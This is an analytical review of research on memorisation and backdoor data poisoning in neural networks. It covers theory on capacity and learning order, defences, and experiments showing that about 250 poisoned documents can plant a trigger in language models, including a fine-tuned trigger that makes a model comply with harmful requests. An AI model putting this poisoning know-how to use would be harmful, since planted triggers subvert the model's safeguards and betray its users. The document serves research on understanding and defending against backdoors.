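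In *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Chaibub Neto (2018) reached a similar conclusion about dropout using networks trained only on true labels. He trained small networks to tell pullovers from coats, then trained a simpler classifier to predict shuffled labels from the features in their last hidden layer. He tested this classifier on copies of the training pictures with 5% or 10% of the pixels scrambled. Shuffled labels have nothing to do with clothing, so the classifier could beat chance only if the features retained details of individual pictures. Dropout reduced this memorising, and the networks still learned to tell pullovers from coats.

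Feldman interprets the results of Arpit and colleagues differently. He points out that almost all the regularised networks trained on the true labels still reached nearly perfect training accuracy, while their accuracy on new pictures was at most 78%. By his Lemma 4.2, this gap implies an average memorisation score of roughly 0.22 or more, so these networks had memorised many true labels, regardless of how they handled random ones.

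This part of his reply seems right. To fit random labels in ten classes, a network has to memorise about 90% of them, and a regulariser could well slow that down while leaving enough capacity to memorise a fifth of the true labels. The regularisation experiment therefore supports the claim Arpit and colleagues make in the body of their paper, that regularisers can greatly slow the memorising of noise without much effect on learning from real data, but not the broader claim that a network can do without memorising.

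Feldman also discusses two regularisers that did keep the network from fitting all the true labels, with training accuracy of around 97%. One blanked out random parts of each picture and the other added random noise. With both, accuracy on new pictures fell along with the ability to fit random labels, as his theory would predict. But both also destroy information in the pictures, which would lower accuracy even if memorising were useless. The removal experiments he later ran with Chiyuan Zhang are much better evidence for his theory, because they changed which examples the network could memorise without altering the pictures.

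Neither side of this dispute offers much guidance on how to stop a backdoor. Chatterjee suggests modifying gradient descent to suppress directions that only a few examples support. That should reduce memorisation of isolated wrong labels, but if thousands of poisoned examples share a trigger, they support a strong direction that would probably survive.

### How fast networks learn poisoned examples

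A single negative review labelled "positive" looks like noise, so a network should fit it late. If many such reviews contain the same trigger, their gradients share a direction and the network should learn the association earlier, though how early depends on competition from ordinary patterns.

The numerical example above gives a rough estimate: m examples whose gradients have a shared part of length s speed up learning in the shared direction by about ms². Suppose that each class in a photograph dataset has 4,500 clean pictures with s = 0.2, because pictures of cats vary a great deal, and that poisoned pictures have s = 0.6, because the trigger is always the same. (Both values of s are invented.) The clean pictures then give a boost of 180, while 50 poisoned pictures give 18, 500 give 180 and 5,000 give 1,800. In this example, a network learns the trigger later than the ordinary classes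 if 50 pictures carry it, and much earlier if 5,000 do. The calculation leaves out the ordinary features of the poisoned pictures, which count as evidence against the wrong label and would slow learning of the trigger further.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) applied nine backdoor attacks to CIFAR-10, each time poisoning 5,000 training pictures, or 10%, which is a very high share. In all nine cases, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned pictures than on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned pictures was almost zero after two passes. This loss tended to fall fastest for the attacks with the highest success rates. For a simple patch trigger, it fell faster when 10% of the pictures were poisoned than when 5% or 1% were.

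These results led to a defence against poisoned training data. For the first 20 passes, the training procedure pushes the loss on an example back up whenever it drops below 0.5. The loss on poisoned pictures tends to stay below this limit anyway because the network learns them quickly. The procedure then selects the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and later trains the network to stop predicting their labels. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 97.73% to 7.69%.

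The difference in speed didn't last long without this intervention. After 20 passes of ordinary training, Li and colleagues took the 1% of CIFAR-10 pictures with the lowest loss. Only 26% of these were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from picking at random. By then the network had also learned many clean pictures very well. On a dataset of traffic signs the figure was 89%, so how well low loss identifies poisoned pictures varies a lot between datasets.

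In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined a wider range of conditions, again using CIFAR-10 but with a different network. They followed three attacks. BadNets adds a small patch, Blended faintly mixes a second image into the whole picture, and SIG adds a pattern of waves. In most cases the loss fell faster on poisoned pictures than on clean ones, and it fell faster still when a larger share of the pictures was poisoned or the trigger was stronger. The ms² calculation would suggest both effects.

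BadNets was the exception. The loss on its poisoned pictures fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, although the patch had a high success rate on the finished network. Wu and colleagues believe the patch was too small to withstand augmentation, the random changes, such as cropping and flipping, that many training procedures make to pictures. This is plausible, because a crop that removes the patch leaves a mislabelled photograph with no trigger, which the network has to treat as noise.

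They didn't test this explanation by training without augmentation. Li and colleagues did train without it, and their loss on BadNets pictures fell to almost zero within two passes. This supports the explanation somewhat, but the two teams' networks and other settings also differed, so the comparison isn't a proper test. It would be easy to train the same network on the same poisoned data with and without augmentation.

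Wu and colleagues also counted how often the network forgot an example, meaning that it matched the example's label after one training pass but not after the next. In the Blended attack, the network forgot poisoned pictures less often as the share of poisoned pictures or the strength of the trigger increased. It forgot them less often than clean pictures only when both were high enough. So a network doesn't always retain a trigger rule better than ordinary knowledge, especially when it has few examples of the trigger or the trigger is faint.

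Their most direct test of gradient agreement used a ratio computed for each parameter:

(average gradient)² / variance of the gradient across examples

A high ratio means that most examples push the parameter the same way. For the Blended attack, the ratio was much higher among poisoned pictures than among clean ones at every poisoning rate, particularly early in training. Individual poisoned pictures also had larger gradients. Even so, when only 0.1% of the pictures (50) were poisoned, their combined effect on the network was weak.

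The ratios fit the explanation, but the comparison isn't quite fair. All the poisoned pictures had the same target label, while the clean ones belonged to ten classes and pushed the network in different directions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the shared target label could explain the higher agreement. Clean pictures from a single class would be a better control group, as would mislabelled pictures that share a target label but have no trigger.

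They also found that early learning can be an unreliable sign of poison. They tested the defence of Li and colleagues against an attack that adds triggers only to correctly labelled pictures. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, all 500 pictures the defence picked out carried the trigger, but with 5% poisoned, none did. Li and colleagues had reported success against a similar attack with only 1% of the data poisoned, so the details of training evidently matter too.

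This makes it less surprising that the James Bond classifier learned the title's effect more slowly than it learned ordinary reviews, since far fewer examples shared the title than the ordinary patterns. The claim that networks learn triggers early is well supported for strong triggers that appear in thousands of pictures, but much less so for the rare associations that this kind of explanation usually addresses.

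### The order of learning in language models

The 2017 experiments used small image networks that went through the same data many times, so they may not be a good guide to language models, but recent work has found the same order in at least one controlled case. *Reason to Rote* describes models that learned addition from examples, some with wrong answers. One such example gave 7143 as the sum of 3012 and 2473. At first the models answered 5485, the correct sum, even though no training example had given them that answer. After 4,000 training steps they gave the right answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, and they memorised the wrong answers only later.

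The separation is even clearer here than in the image experiments, because the models' accuracy on the mislabelled sums closely matched their accuracy on new ones during the first stage. By the end, the models reproduced almost all the wrong answers and still solved almost all new sums correctly, whereas fitting the noise had made the image networks of Arpit and colleagues somewhat less accurate on new pictures.

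*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes training transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on an artificial grammar whose symbols belong to nested categories. The models generalised from the most abstract patterns first, rather than learning narrow categories and then combining those that behave alike into broader ones. Early in training, they already predicted sequences they had never seen. The same thing happened when the researchers rearranged the order of the categories in six different ways. The researchers warn that it isn't easy to extrapolate from this to large language models.

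The result shows that the phrase "simple patterns first" is ambiguous. A rule such as "this title means positive" is simple because it depends on a single cue, but it is also narrow because it applies to very few sentences. Wu and colleagues explain that networks learn poisoned pictures quickly because going straight from a trigger to a label is simple. If breadth matters more than simplicity, a model should learn such a rule late unless the trigger is common.

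The order is less clear in models trained on large collections of text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) compares passages that models memorise with control passages that they don't. The loss on both levelled off after about 5,000 training steps, around when the models stopped improving on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. A shared mechanism for memorising formed in the first layer during the first 10,000 steps. From about step 10,000, it was also possible to predict which passages a model would memorise, and for most models these predictions were best soon afterwards. The study concludes that most of the machinery for memorising forms early and that later training mainly refines and maintains existing memories.

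The models had learned much of their grammar by the time the predictions started to work, so this result doesn't reverse the order found in 2017. But it contradicts the idea that memorising starts late, once a model has run out of patterns to learn. Stopping training early would therefore be a less dependable way to avoid memorisation in language models than the image experiments suggest.

Nobody knows the best possible prediction for a passage of ordinary English, so a low loss may come from memory or from a good grasp of the language. Artificial languages avoid this problem because the best possible score can be calculated. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* uses ten of them to test whether a model memorises training strings only after it has learned the language as well as it can. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning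 Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses a grammar for which perfect knowledge gives a score of −14.51 bits and no knowledge gives 0. If the scores for training strings and new strings fall together towards −14.51, the model is learning the grammar. If the score for training strings falls below −14.51, the model must have memorised some of them, because knowledge of the grammar alone cannot produce a lower score.

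A similar comparison would improve the evidence on backdoors. Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues report the loss on poisoned training pictures, which falls whether a network learns the trigger or memorises each picture. Testing the training triggers on new pictures after every pass through the training data would distinguish the two. If the triggers' success rate rose as fast as the training loss fell, the network would be learning a rule from the start. If it lagged behind, the network would have memorised individual pictures first.

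## When a model has room for a trigger rule

A network can learn a trigger rule only if it can represent that rule alongside its ordinary task. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) defined spare capacity in these terms and proved that, in their setting, a backdoor can exist if and only if there is spare capacity.

### The definition and the theorem

The setting has two labels, +1 and −1. H is the set of all classifiers that training could produce, and one member, h*, gives every input its true label. Ordinary inputs come from a source D. A trigger changes an input without changing its true label, just as a stop sign with a sticker is still a stop sign. The attacker plants m poisoned examples, made by adding the trigger to random inputs from outside the target class. The learner then picks a classifier from H that makes the fewest training mistakes.

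An attack succeeds if some classifier in H fits all the clean and poisoned examples, and if the classifier the learner chooses very probably gives the target label to nearly all new triggered inputs. Both conditions must hold for any number of clean examples.

The memorisation capacity is the largest number k of separate, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k that a model could label in any way at all and still do its task perfectly. For every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, H must contain a classifier ĥ with

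ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and Pr[ĥ(x) = h*(x)] = 1 for x drawn from D

Such sets must have probability zero among ordinary inputs, because otherwise one of the two labels would cost some accuracy.

For a backdoor, the relevant sets are those that a trigger produces when the attacker applies it to every input outside the target class. If the capacity for these sets is 0, no attack succeeds. If it is at least 1, an attack exists with m of the order of

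(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of new triggered inputs that may escape and δ is the chance that the attack fails. V is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way.

The proof that spare room is enough has two steps. First, a model with spare room can fit all the examples. Second, by standard learning theory, a classifier that fits enough random poisoned examples also works on most new poisoned examples, so a backdoor generalises for the same reason as any other learned rule.

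Conversely, suppose an attack succeeds however accurate the classifier must be on ordinary inputs. The triggered inputs must then have probability zero in D, since the backdoored classifier mislabels them. H contains both h*, which gives them their true label, and a backdoored classifier that gives them the other one. They can therefore take either label without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the capacity is at least 1.

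The formula for m is a poor guide to real attacks. For linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs, V is about 3,000, so with ε = 0.1 the expression exceeds 30,000, while 50 sentences were enough for the James Bond attack. Peinemann and colleagues also note that the number can be very large when the permitted error is small. The formula does establish that m need not grow with the amount of clean data.

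### One problem with room and one without

Suppose each input is three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and x₃ is always 0 in ordinary data. The true label is the sign of x₁, whose absolute value is between 1 and 5. H contains all linear classifiers of the form sign(w · x), and the trigger adds 0.1 to x₃.

- The classifier sign(x₁ + 100x₃) labels every ordinary input correctly, because x₃ = 0.
- On a triggered input its score is x₁ + 10, which is at least 5, so the label is always +1.
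- With −100 in place of 100, the score is at most −5, so the label is always −1.

The triggered inputs can take either label without loss of accuracy, and the capacity is at least 1. More generally, Manoj and Blum show that the capacity is at least d − s when the data occupy only s of d dimensions, so the model has room for d − s separate triggers at once. If d is large enough compared with s, a random direction will very probably work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the data lie.

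Suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a disc, with none on the vertical line through its centre. An input's true label depends on which side of that line it is on, and H contains only straight boundaries through the centre.

- A boundary tilted by θ degrees disagrees with the true one in two thin wedges, which together cover θ/180 of the disc.
- Ordinary inputs fall in those wedges, so any tilt at all costs accuracy.
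- Only the true boundary does the task perfectly, and it gives each input one fixed label. The capacity is 0.

A model with zero capacity can't learn a backdoor without misclassifying some ordinary inputs, but it may misclassify only a few. For example, a trigger might move every positive input into a one-degree wedge beside the boundary. Tilting the boundary by one degree would then misclassify all the triggered inputs but only 0.56% of ordinary ones. With 10,000 clean training examples, that is about 56 mistakes, so a learner that minimises mistakes would tilt the boundary once the attacker had planted more than 56 poisoned examples. With a million clean examples, the attacker would need more than 5,600, so without spare capacity, the number of poisoned examples this attack needs grows with the dataset.

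A flexible model can also have room for a trigger rule when ordinary inputs leave no gaps. Manoj and Blum consider inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and classifiers whose label can change only a limited number of times over that range. If the true label changes once and the model allows five changes, the four spare changes are enough to relabel two isolated points. Neural networks presumably have plenty of this flexibility, since they fit random labels easily, but Manoj and Blum calculate the capacity only for much simpler models.

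### Keeping rare examples without the spare room

The memorisation Feldman describes makes a model more accurate on rare groups that occur in ordinary data. The capacity in Manoj and Blum's theory concerns inputs that ordinary data never contain, so a model could lose all of it and be just as accurate on ordinary data. Manoj and Blum also draw this distinction, describing their version as excess on top of the learning problem.

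A model can memorise singletons without having room for a trigger rule, at least in principle. For example, a lookup table could store a label for every training photograph but blank out the bottom right corner of each image before looking it up. It could memorise any singleton that differs from the other photographs outside that corner, and no sticker in the corner could change its answer. But this works only because the designer knew where the trigger would be.

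Without such knowledge, it is hard to remove only the spare room. Manoj and Blum prove that limiting the size of a linear classifier's weights can expose a backdoor, and the three-number example shows why this works and what drawback it might have. Suppose every score must be at least 1 in the right direction. A weight vector of length 1 is enough for the ordinary data. A trigger of length 0.1 has to move a score from −1 to +1, which takes a weight vector of length at least 2/0.1 = 20. If the length is limited to 1, the learner can't fit a heavily poisoned training set, and the remaining errors are a sign that something is wrong.

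But suppose the honest data also include a rare group only 0.1 away from a common group with the other label. By the same calculation, separating those two groups requires a length of at least 20. The learner must then either misclassify the rare group or raise the limit so far that it no longer excludes the trigger.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar conflict in practical defences. Levine and Feizi's method guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same if an attacker changes up to a fixed number of training examples. The guarantee needs features that are good enough for the task and each occur in more examples than the attacker can change. Khaddaj and colleagues object, citing Feldman, that many useful features are too rare for that. The method can therefore protect against only a limited number of poisoned examples while keeping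 its accuracy competitive.

### Filtering and robust learning

In the second half of their paper, Manoj and Blum assume that the learner knows the family F of possible triggers, though not which one the attacker used. They measure a classifier's robust loss, which counts an example as a mistake if any trigger in F makes the classifier give it the wrong label:

robust loss of h on S = share of (x, y) in S for which h(trigger(x)) ≠ y for some trigger in F

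F also includes the option of leaving the input alone, so a low robust loss implies good ordinary accuracy too.

Robust generalisation and filtering are then nearly equivalent tasks. Robust generalisation means producing a classifier with low robust loss on new inputs, despite a poisoned training set. Filtering means selecting a part of the training set on which minimising the robust loss produces such a classifier. If at most a third of the data is poisoned, a good enough filter yields a robust classifier. Conversely, if at most a sixth is poisoned, a learner that can tolerate twice the actual share of poison yields a filter. Both results require enough clean data.

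So if a training method can resist every trigger in F, the poison can also be filtered out. A defender who finds that filtering needs too much data can't avoid the problem by using a better training method. The equivalence extends to computing time only if the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently, which isn't always possible. It also doesn't cover triggers outside F, and a real defender rarely knows F.

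The theorem is less reassuring for rare groups, because it allows the filter to discard any small share of the honest examples. In Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang's experiment on CIFAR-100, removing the most influential training pictures, about 2% of the total, lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. A filter could therefore keep 98% of the honest data, as the theorem requires, and still lose most of the benefit of memorising rare examples.

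### When the network doesn't need the trigger

Every poisoned example in Manoj and Blum's theory has a wrong label, so the model can't fit it with the ordinary rule alone. If the label is right, the model can fit the example without learning anything about the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) tested whether models learn the trigger when the labels are right.

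The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes, and put a small corner pattern on pictures from one class at a time, leaving the labels correct. The pattern had little effect. Even when a quarter of the target class (1,250 pictures) carried it, the pattern made the network misclassify more than half of the test pictures from other classes in only one of the ten cases.

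The researchers then used pictures altered to be hard for a network to classify, although the labels still looked right to a person. With only 75 such pictures, the success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. The type of network and the trigger were the same in both cases, so spare room can't explain the difference.

The phrase classifier used earlier for the James Bond attack behaves the same way. An association forms mainly when the text around the trigger doesn't already predict the right label, because otherwise the example barely changes the trigger's weight.

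Turner and colleagues also measured the loss on the hard pictures with the trigger removed, and found that it stayed high throughout training. With the trigger present, the loss was about as low as on clean pictures, and often lower. The network was evidently classifying these pictures by the trigger and had not learned to recognise what they showed. When every training picture of a class carried the trigger, the finished network misclassified that whole class when the trigger was absent.

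However, a little random noise on the pictures strengthened the attack but a lot weakened it, so difficulty alone does not guarantee a strong attack. Turner and colleagues suggest that if a picture has no recognisable content left, the model can fit it by learning only a weak association with the trigger, which the content of a normal picture then outweighs at test time. In the James Bond attack, the carriers were clearly negative, so the title had to outweigh strong evidence during training.

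Khaddaj and colleagues later repeated the comparison and found a smaller contrast. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the trigger lowered accuracy from about 87% to 42% when the poisoned pictures were hard to classify, and to 72% when they were easy. Doubling the rate for the easy pictures lowered accuracy to 52%. A network seems to learn a trigger from easy pictures too, but to need many more of them.

Wu and colleagues attributed the slow learning of the BadNets patch in *BackdoorBench* to random cropping and flipping. Another test by Turner and colleagues makes this explanation more likely. They trained networks with and without random cropping and flipping, and found that it made a trigger pattern in one corner almost useless. However, they tested only one class, and they measured the trigger's success rather than how quickly the networks learned it.

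### Whether a trigger is an anomaly or a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature. Their argument challenges the many defences that treat a backdoor as a set of memorised anomalies and look for poisoned examples as outliers. To illustrate it, they pasted hats onto cats in ImageNet photographs without changing the labels. The trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to images of other things. A tennis ball works as a trigger in ImageNet without any tampering, and Liu and colleagues found that deer antlers do the same in CIFAR-10.

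This argument rests on examples rather than a proof, but it is hard to fault. The dataset would be the same whether an attacker added the hats or the photographer liked cats in hats, so a method that uses only the dataset must give the same result in both cases.

Some of these triggers also fall outside Manoj and Blum's theory. Hats occur in ordinary photographs, so a rule that labels every photograph containing a hat as "cat" would reduce accuracy, and their definition includes only rules that do not reduce it.

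To measure how a network learns a feature, Khaddaj and colleagues define g(k) as the average output on an example that has the feature but was left out of training, when k training examples have it. The feature's strength is the effect of one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Researchers put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures (500 in all), changed their labels to a target label, and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. The more poisoned pictures a network had trained on, the more strongly it favoured the target label on poisoned pictures it had not trained on. The number of poisoned pictures did not affect its output on clean ones.

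This result counts against the anomaly view, because if the network had stored each poisoned picture separately, training on the others would have made no difference to one that was left out. But a random half of the data nearly always contains between 215 and 285 of the 500 poisoned pictures, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when there are only one or five, where separate storage is most plausible.

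With 5% of the pictures poisoned, adding more poisoned pictures had almost no effect on networks trained on half the data, but networks trained on only 30% still responded. The association had evidently saturated at around 1,250 examples, after which each example looks unimportant on its own, as its memorisation score would suggest.

Outlier defences have had mixed results. In one experiment with 1.5% of the pictures poisoned and mislabelled, the backdoor reduced accuracy on triggered pictures to 19.9%. Activation clustering, which looks for unusual groups in the network's internal representation, left accuracy at 19.7%, and a related method, spectral signatures, raised it to 31.0%. Khaddaj and colleagues' defence, which removes the examples that most strengthen the network's predictions on one another, restored it to 85.1%. Against poisoned pictures with correct labels, spectral signatures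 did about as well as this defence in three of four experiments. In the fourth, accuracy on triggered pictures was 71.9% with spectral signatures and 84.7% with Khaddaj and colleagues' defence.

Poisoned examples also stand out if the defender has some clean data to compare them with. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean pictures and applied it to a training set of 50,000 that included 100 mislabelled, poisoned ones. The 300 pictures with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, when chance would give fewer than one. So examples that are anomalies to someone who knows the right labels can still form a regular pattern within the poisoned dataset.

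Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that their defence assumes the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Their example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, which a network learns quickly from a few extra pictures. According to Feldman's theory, a network needs such rare groups. After the defence removed 10% or 20% of the training set, accuracy on clean pictures was 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points lower. Without a comparison with random removals, it is unclear how much of this drop came from losing rare groups.

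### Predicting success from the geometry of the data

Memorisation capacity is about whether a backdoor can exist. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate how strong the trigger has to be. Their data form two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker shifts a share π of one class by a distance α in the trigger's direction and relabels those points. The model is a single quadratic neuron,

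f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

If β is fixed at 0, the model is a linear classifier. Otherwise, its output can also depend on the square of a feature u · x. Seddik and Seddik assume that training has aligned u with the trigger.

On clean data, the best value of β is 0, so the quadratic part is spare capacity. Poisoning gives β a value proportional to πα². On a triggered input, (u · x)² is roughly proportional to α², so the quadratic part changes the score by an amount proportional to πα⁴, while the linear part changes it by an amount proportional to only πα². For the attack to keep working as π shrinks, α must grow like π^(−1/2) in the linear model but only like π^(−1/4) in the quadratic one. Accuracy on clean data stays almost the same in both models.

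The table applies their formulas for small π to a problem where the best clean classifier is 93% accurate and the attacker wants a 90% success rate. Trigger strength is in units of the spread within a class.

| Share of the class poisoned | Strength needed, linear model | Strength needed, quadratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

A network that learns its own features may be much easier to backdoor than linear theory suggests. The required trigger strength followed the predicted slopes in simulations based on the averages and spreads of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures. However, the simulations used random points instead of the pictures themselves, and the poisoned share never went below 1%. Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network with fixed and with learned features, and it needed a weaker trigger when the features were learned.

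The square is the same for positive and negative shifts of equal size, so when π is small, subtracting the trigger should work about as well as adding it. The rule would then spread to an unseen trigger, but only because the neuron is quadratic.

Seddik and Seddik write that triggers can be weaker in directions where the data vary a lot, but their formula implies the opposite, because the required strength is proportional to 1/T and T is largest where the data vary least. The formula agrees with Flynn and colleagues, who found low-variance directions the most damaging. In Seddik and Seddik's theory, the trigger has the same strength in training and testing, and success keeps rising towards a ceiling as the trigger gets stronger. Flynn and colleagues strengthen only the training trigger and keep the test trigger fixed, and success eventually falls, so the two results need not conflict. Flynn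 and colleagues also found that accuracy on clean data rises with the strength of the training trigger, because poisoned examples that are easy to fit disturb the rest of the model less.

Seddik and Seddik suggest that their result may explain why, in some experiments on language models, the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grew with the size of the training data. It explains this only partly, because if that number stays fixed while the clean data grow 10,000-fold, the poisoned fraction π falls by the same factor, and the quadratic model still needs a trigger ten times as strong.

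## How many repetitions it takes

"Repetition" can mean four things, and experiments often change several of them at once. The table distinguishes them using the James Bond attack, which had 50 poisoned sentences among 67,439 examples.

| Quantity | Example | Premise it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | One poisoned sentence copied 50 times | Networks fit rare examples |
| Different carriers with the same trigger | 50 different sentences that name the film | Recurring associations become shared patterns |
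| Passes over the data | Training on the whole dataset ten times | Networks fit rare examples |
| Poisoned share | 50 sentences among 67,439, or among 67 million | Networks learn shared patterns early |

Extra copies and extra passes both give a network more chances to fit a particular example. In the toy model with one trigger, extra copies sped up fitting but didn't make the prediction depend more on the trigger, whereas new examples containing the trigger did. Copying also raises the poisoned share of the training data, while an extra pass leaves it unchanged because it repeats the clean data too. That share matters if ordinary patterns compete with the trigger during training. None of the four directly tests the remaining premise, that fitting some inputs shifts predictions on related ones. Testing it requires repeating a text and then checking the model's answers to other questions.

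Researchers studying backdoors have usually measured poisoned data as a share of the training set. Wu and colleagues compare attacks at five poisoning ratios, and Wang and colleagues look for triggers only among elements whose share of the training examples exceeds a threshold. By this measure, attacks on large models look impractical, because 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset is 260 million tokens, which would be hard to plant unnoticed.

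### A fixed count in growing datasets

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters in pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a large collection of text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power well. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They ran each version three times, producing 72 models in total.

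Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The ordinary text and the gibberish varied between documents, so only the trigger and the switch to random text recurred.

The researchers measured the attack's success by having each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is per token, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise exceeded 200 at the end of training for every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016%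 for the largest.

"Near-constant" is a fair description of the required number of poisoned documents over this range, because the backdoor appeared at similar stages of training in models of different sizes, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents. With 500 documents, the results of all the runs overlapped throughout training. The end results alone would also fit a requirement that rose from just over 100 documents for the smallest model to just under 250 for the largest, while the data grew 22-fold.

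Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German, in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from a saved halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. For a given number of poisoned samples, success was similar at every share. It also made little difference whether poisoned batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth.

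When poisoned samples made up half of a batch, the model needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, not just a certain number of samples.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that follows instructions, to refuse harmful requests but comply when three invented Latin-sounding words followed the request. They increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again success depended mainly on the count of poisoned ones. An automated search for a formula that fits the results gave

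success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^N)

where n is the size of the dataset and N the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. The researchers warn that small changes to the data or to the search could lead to a different formula, so it is only a summary of these runs.

In another experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service to switch to German after the trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Each example appeared only once in training, so these results don't depend on repeated passes over the data.

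The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, reducing it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The number needed therefore depends on the training procedure, even for one model and one behaviour.

### Whether the theories predict a fixed count

None of the theories discussed so far set out to predict this result except Seddik and Seddik's, so most of what follows is inference.

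In Feldman's theory, a count is the natural unit, and a subpopulation that appears 250 times among n examples has an estimated frequency of about 250/n. Mislabelling it lowers accuracy less as the dataset grows, by about 0.025 percentage points with a million documents and about 0.001 with 20 million. But the best algorithm in the theory still fits every repeated example, because fitting carries no penalty. The theory is therefore consistent with needing a fixed number of repetitions, but that number could equally be one, so the theory does not explain why 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded.

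Gradient agreement gives a more specific answer. Suppose that a network makes one pass over D examples in batches of B, and that N of the examples carry the trigger. There are D/B training steps, and an average batch contains BN/D poisoned examples. If each poisoned gradient has a part of length s in a shared direction, it moves the parameters by ηs/B in that direction, where η is the learning rate. The total movement is

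(D/B) × (BN/D) × (ηs/B) = ηNs/B

and D cancels out. A larger dataset dilutes the poison in each step but also provides more steps. The idea that dilution protects a model counts the first effect and forgets the second.

The formula is only roughly right about the learning rate. It implies that a 16-fold reduction requires 16 times as many poisoned examples, but the measured increase was 4.5-fold. It also wrongly implies that crowding doesn't matter. One likely reason is that the optimisers normally used for language models rescale each step, so a batch with 50 agreeing examples doesn't move the parameters 50 times as far as a batch with one.

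More importantly, the calculation assumes that the clean data seen between poisoned examples do not weaken the association. The 13-billion-parameter model saw on average one poisoned document per billion tokens, compared with one per 48 million for the smallest model. If the larger model forgot much over such intervals, success would depend on the share of poisoned documents after all. Either it forgot very slowly, or larger models learned more from each document, which would offset the forgetting. Souly and colleagues mention evidence that larger models do learn from fewer examples. The runs that varied only the amount of data covered just a fourfold range in pretraining, but a hundredfold range in fine-tuning.

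The calculation also assumes that clean data never contain the trigger with a different outcome. This is reasonable for invented Latin words, but larger datasets contain more ordinary mentions of James Bond, and training on each one tends to weaken the planted rule. The required count for a naturally occurring trigger should therefore rise with the size of the dataset, perhaps in proportion to it. The experiments on scale don't test this, because they used triggers that would hardly ever appear in ordinary text. Manoj and Blum's theory similarly distinguishes trigger rules that reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs from rules that don't.

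Seddik and Seddik's theory still requires a stronger trigger as the poisoned share of the training data falls. That share fell 22-fold in the pretraining experiments, so the theory's quadratic neuron would need a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, but Souly and colleagues didn't strengthen the trigger for larger models. The theory measures the amount of poisoned data only as a share because it describes the parameters with the lowest average error, not how training reaches them.

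Some kinds of damage still depend on the share of poisoned documents in the training data rather than their number. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that corrupted text raises a model's perplexity on clean text according to an approximate power law in the poisoned share, with an exponent that depends on the model's size and how long it has trained. If that also holds for backdoor documents, the visible harm from a fixed number of them would shrink as the dataset grows, while the backdoor kept working.

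### Harder behaviours need more examples

Producing gibberish and switching language are easy to measure, but they are simple behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that 250 documents might not be enough to teach a frontier model a complicated policy for stealing data, and that such models have far more than 13 billion parameters. The objection is to how far the result extends rather than to the experiments, and Souly and colleagues list complex behaviours among the things they didn't test.

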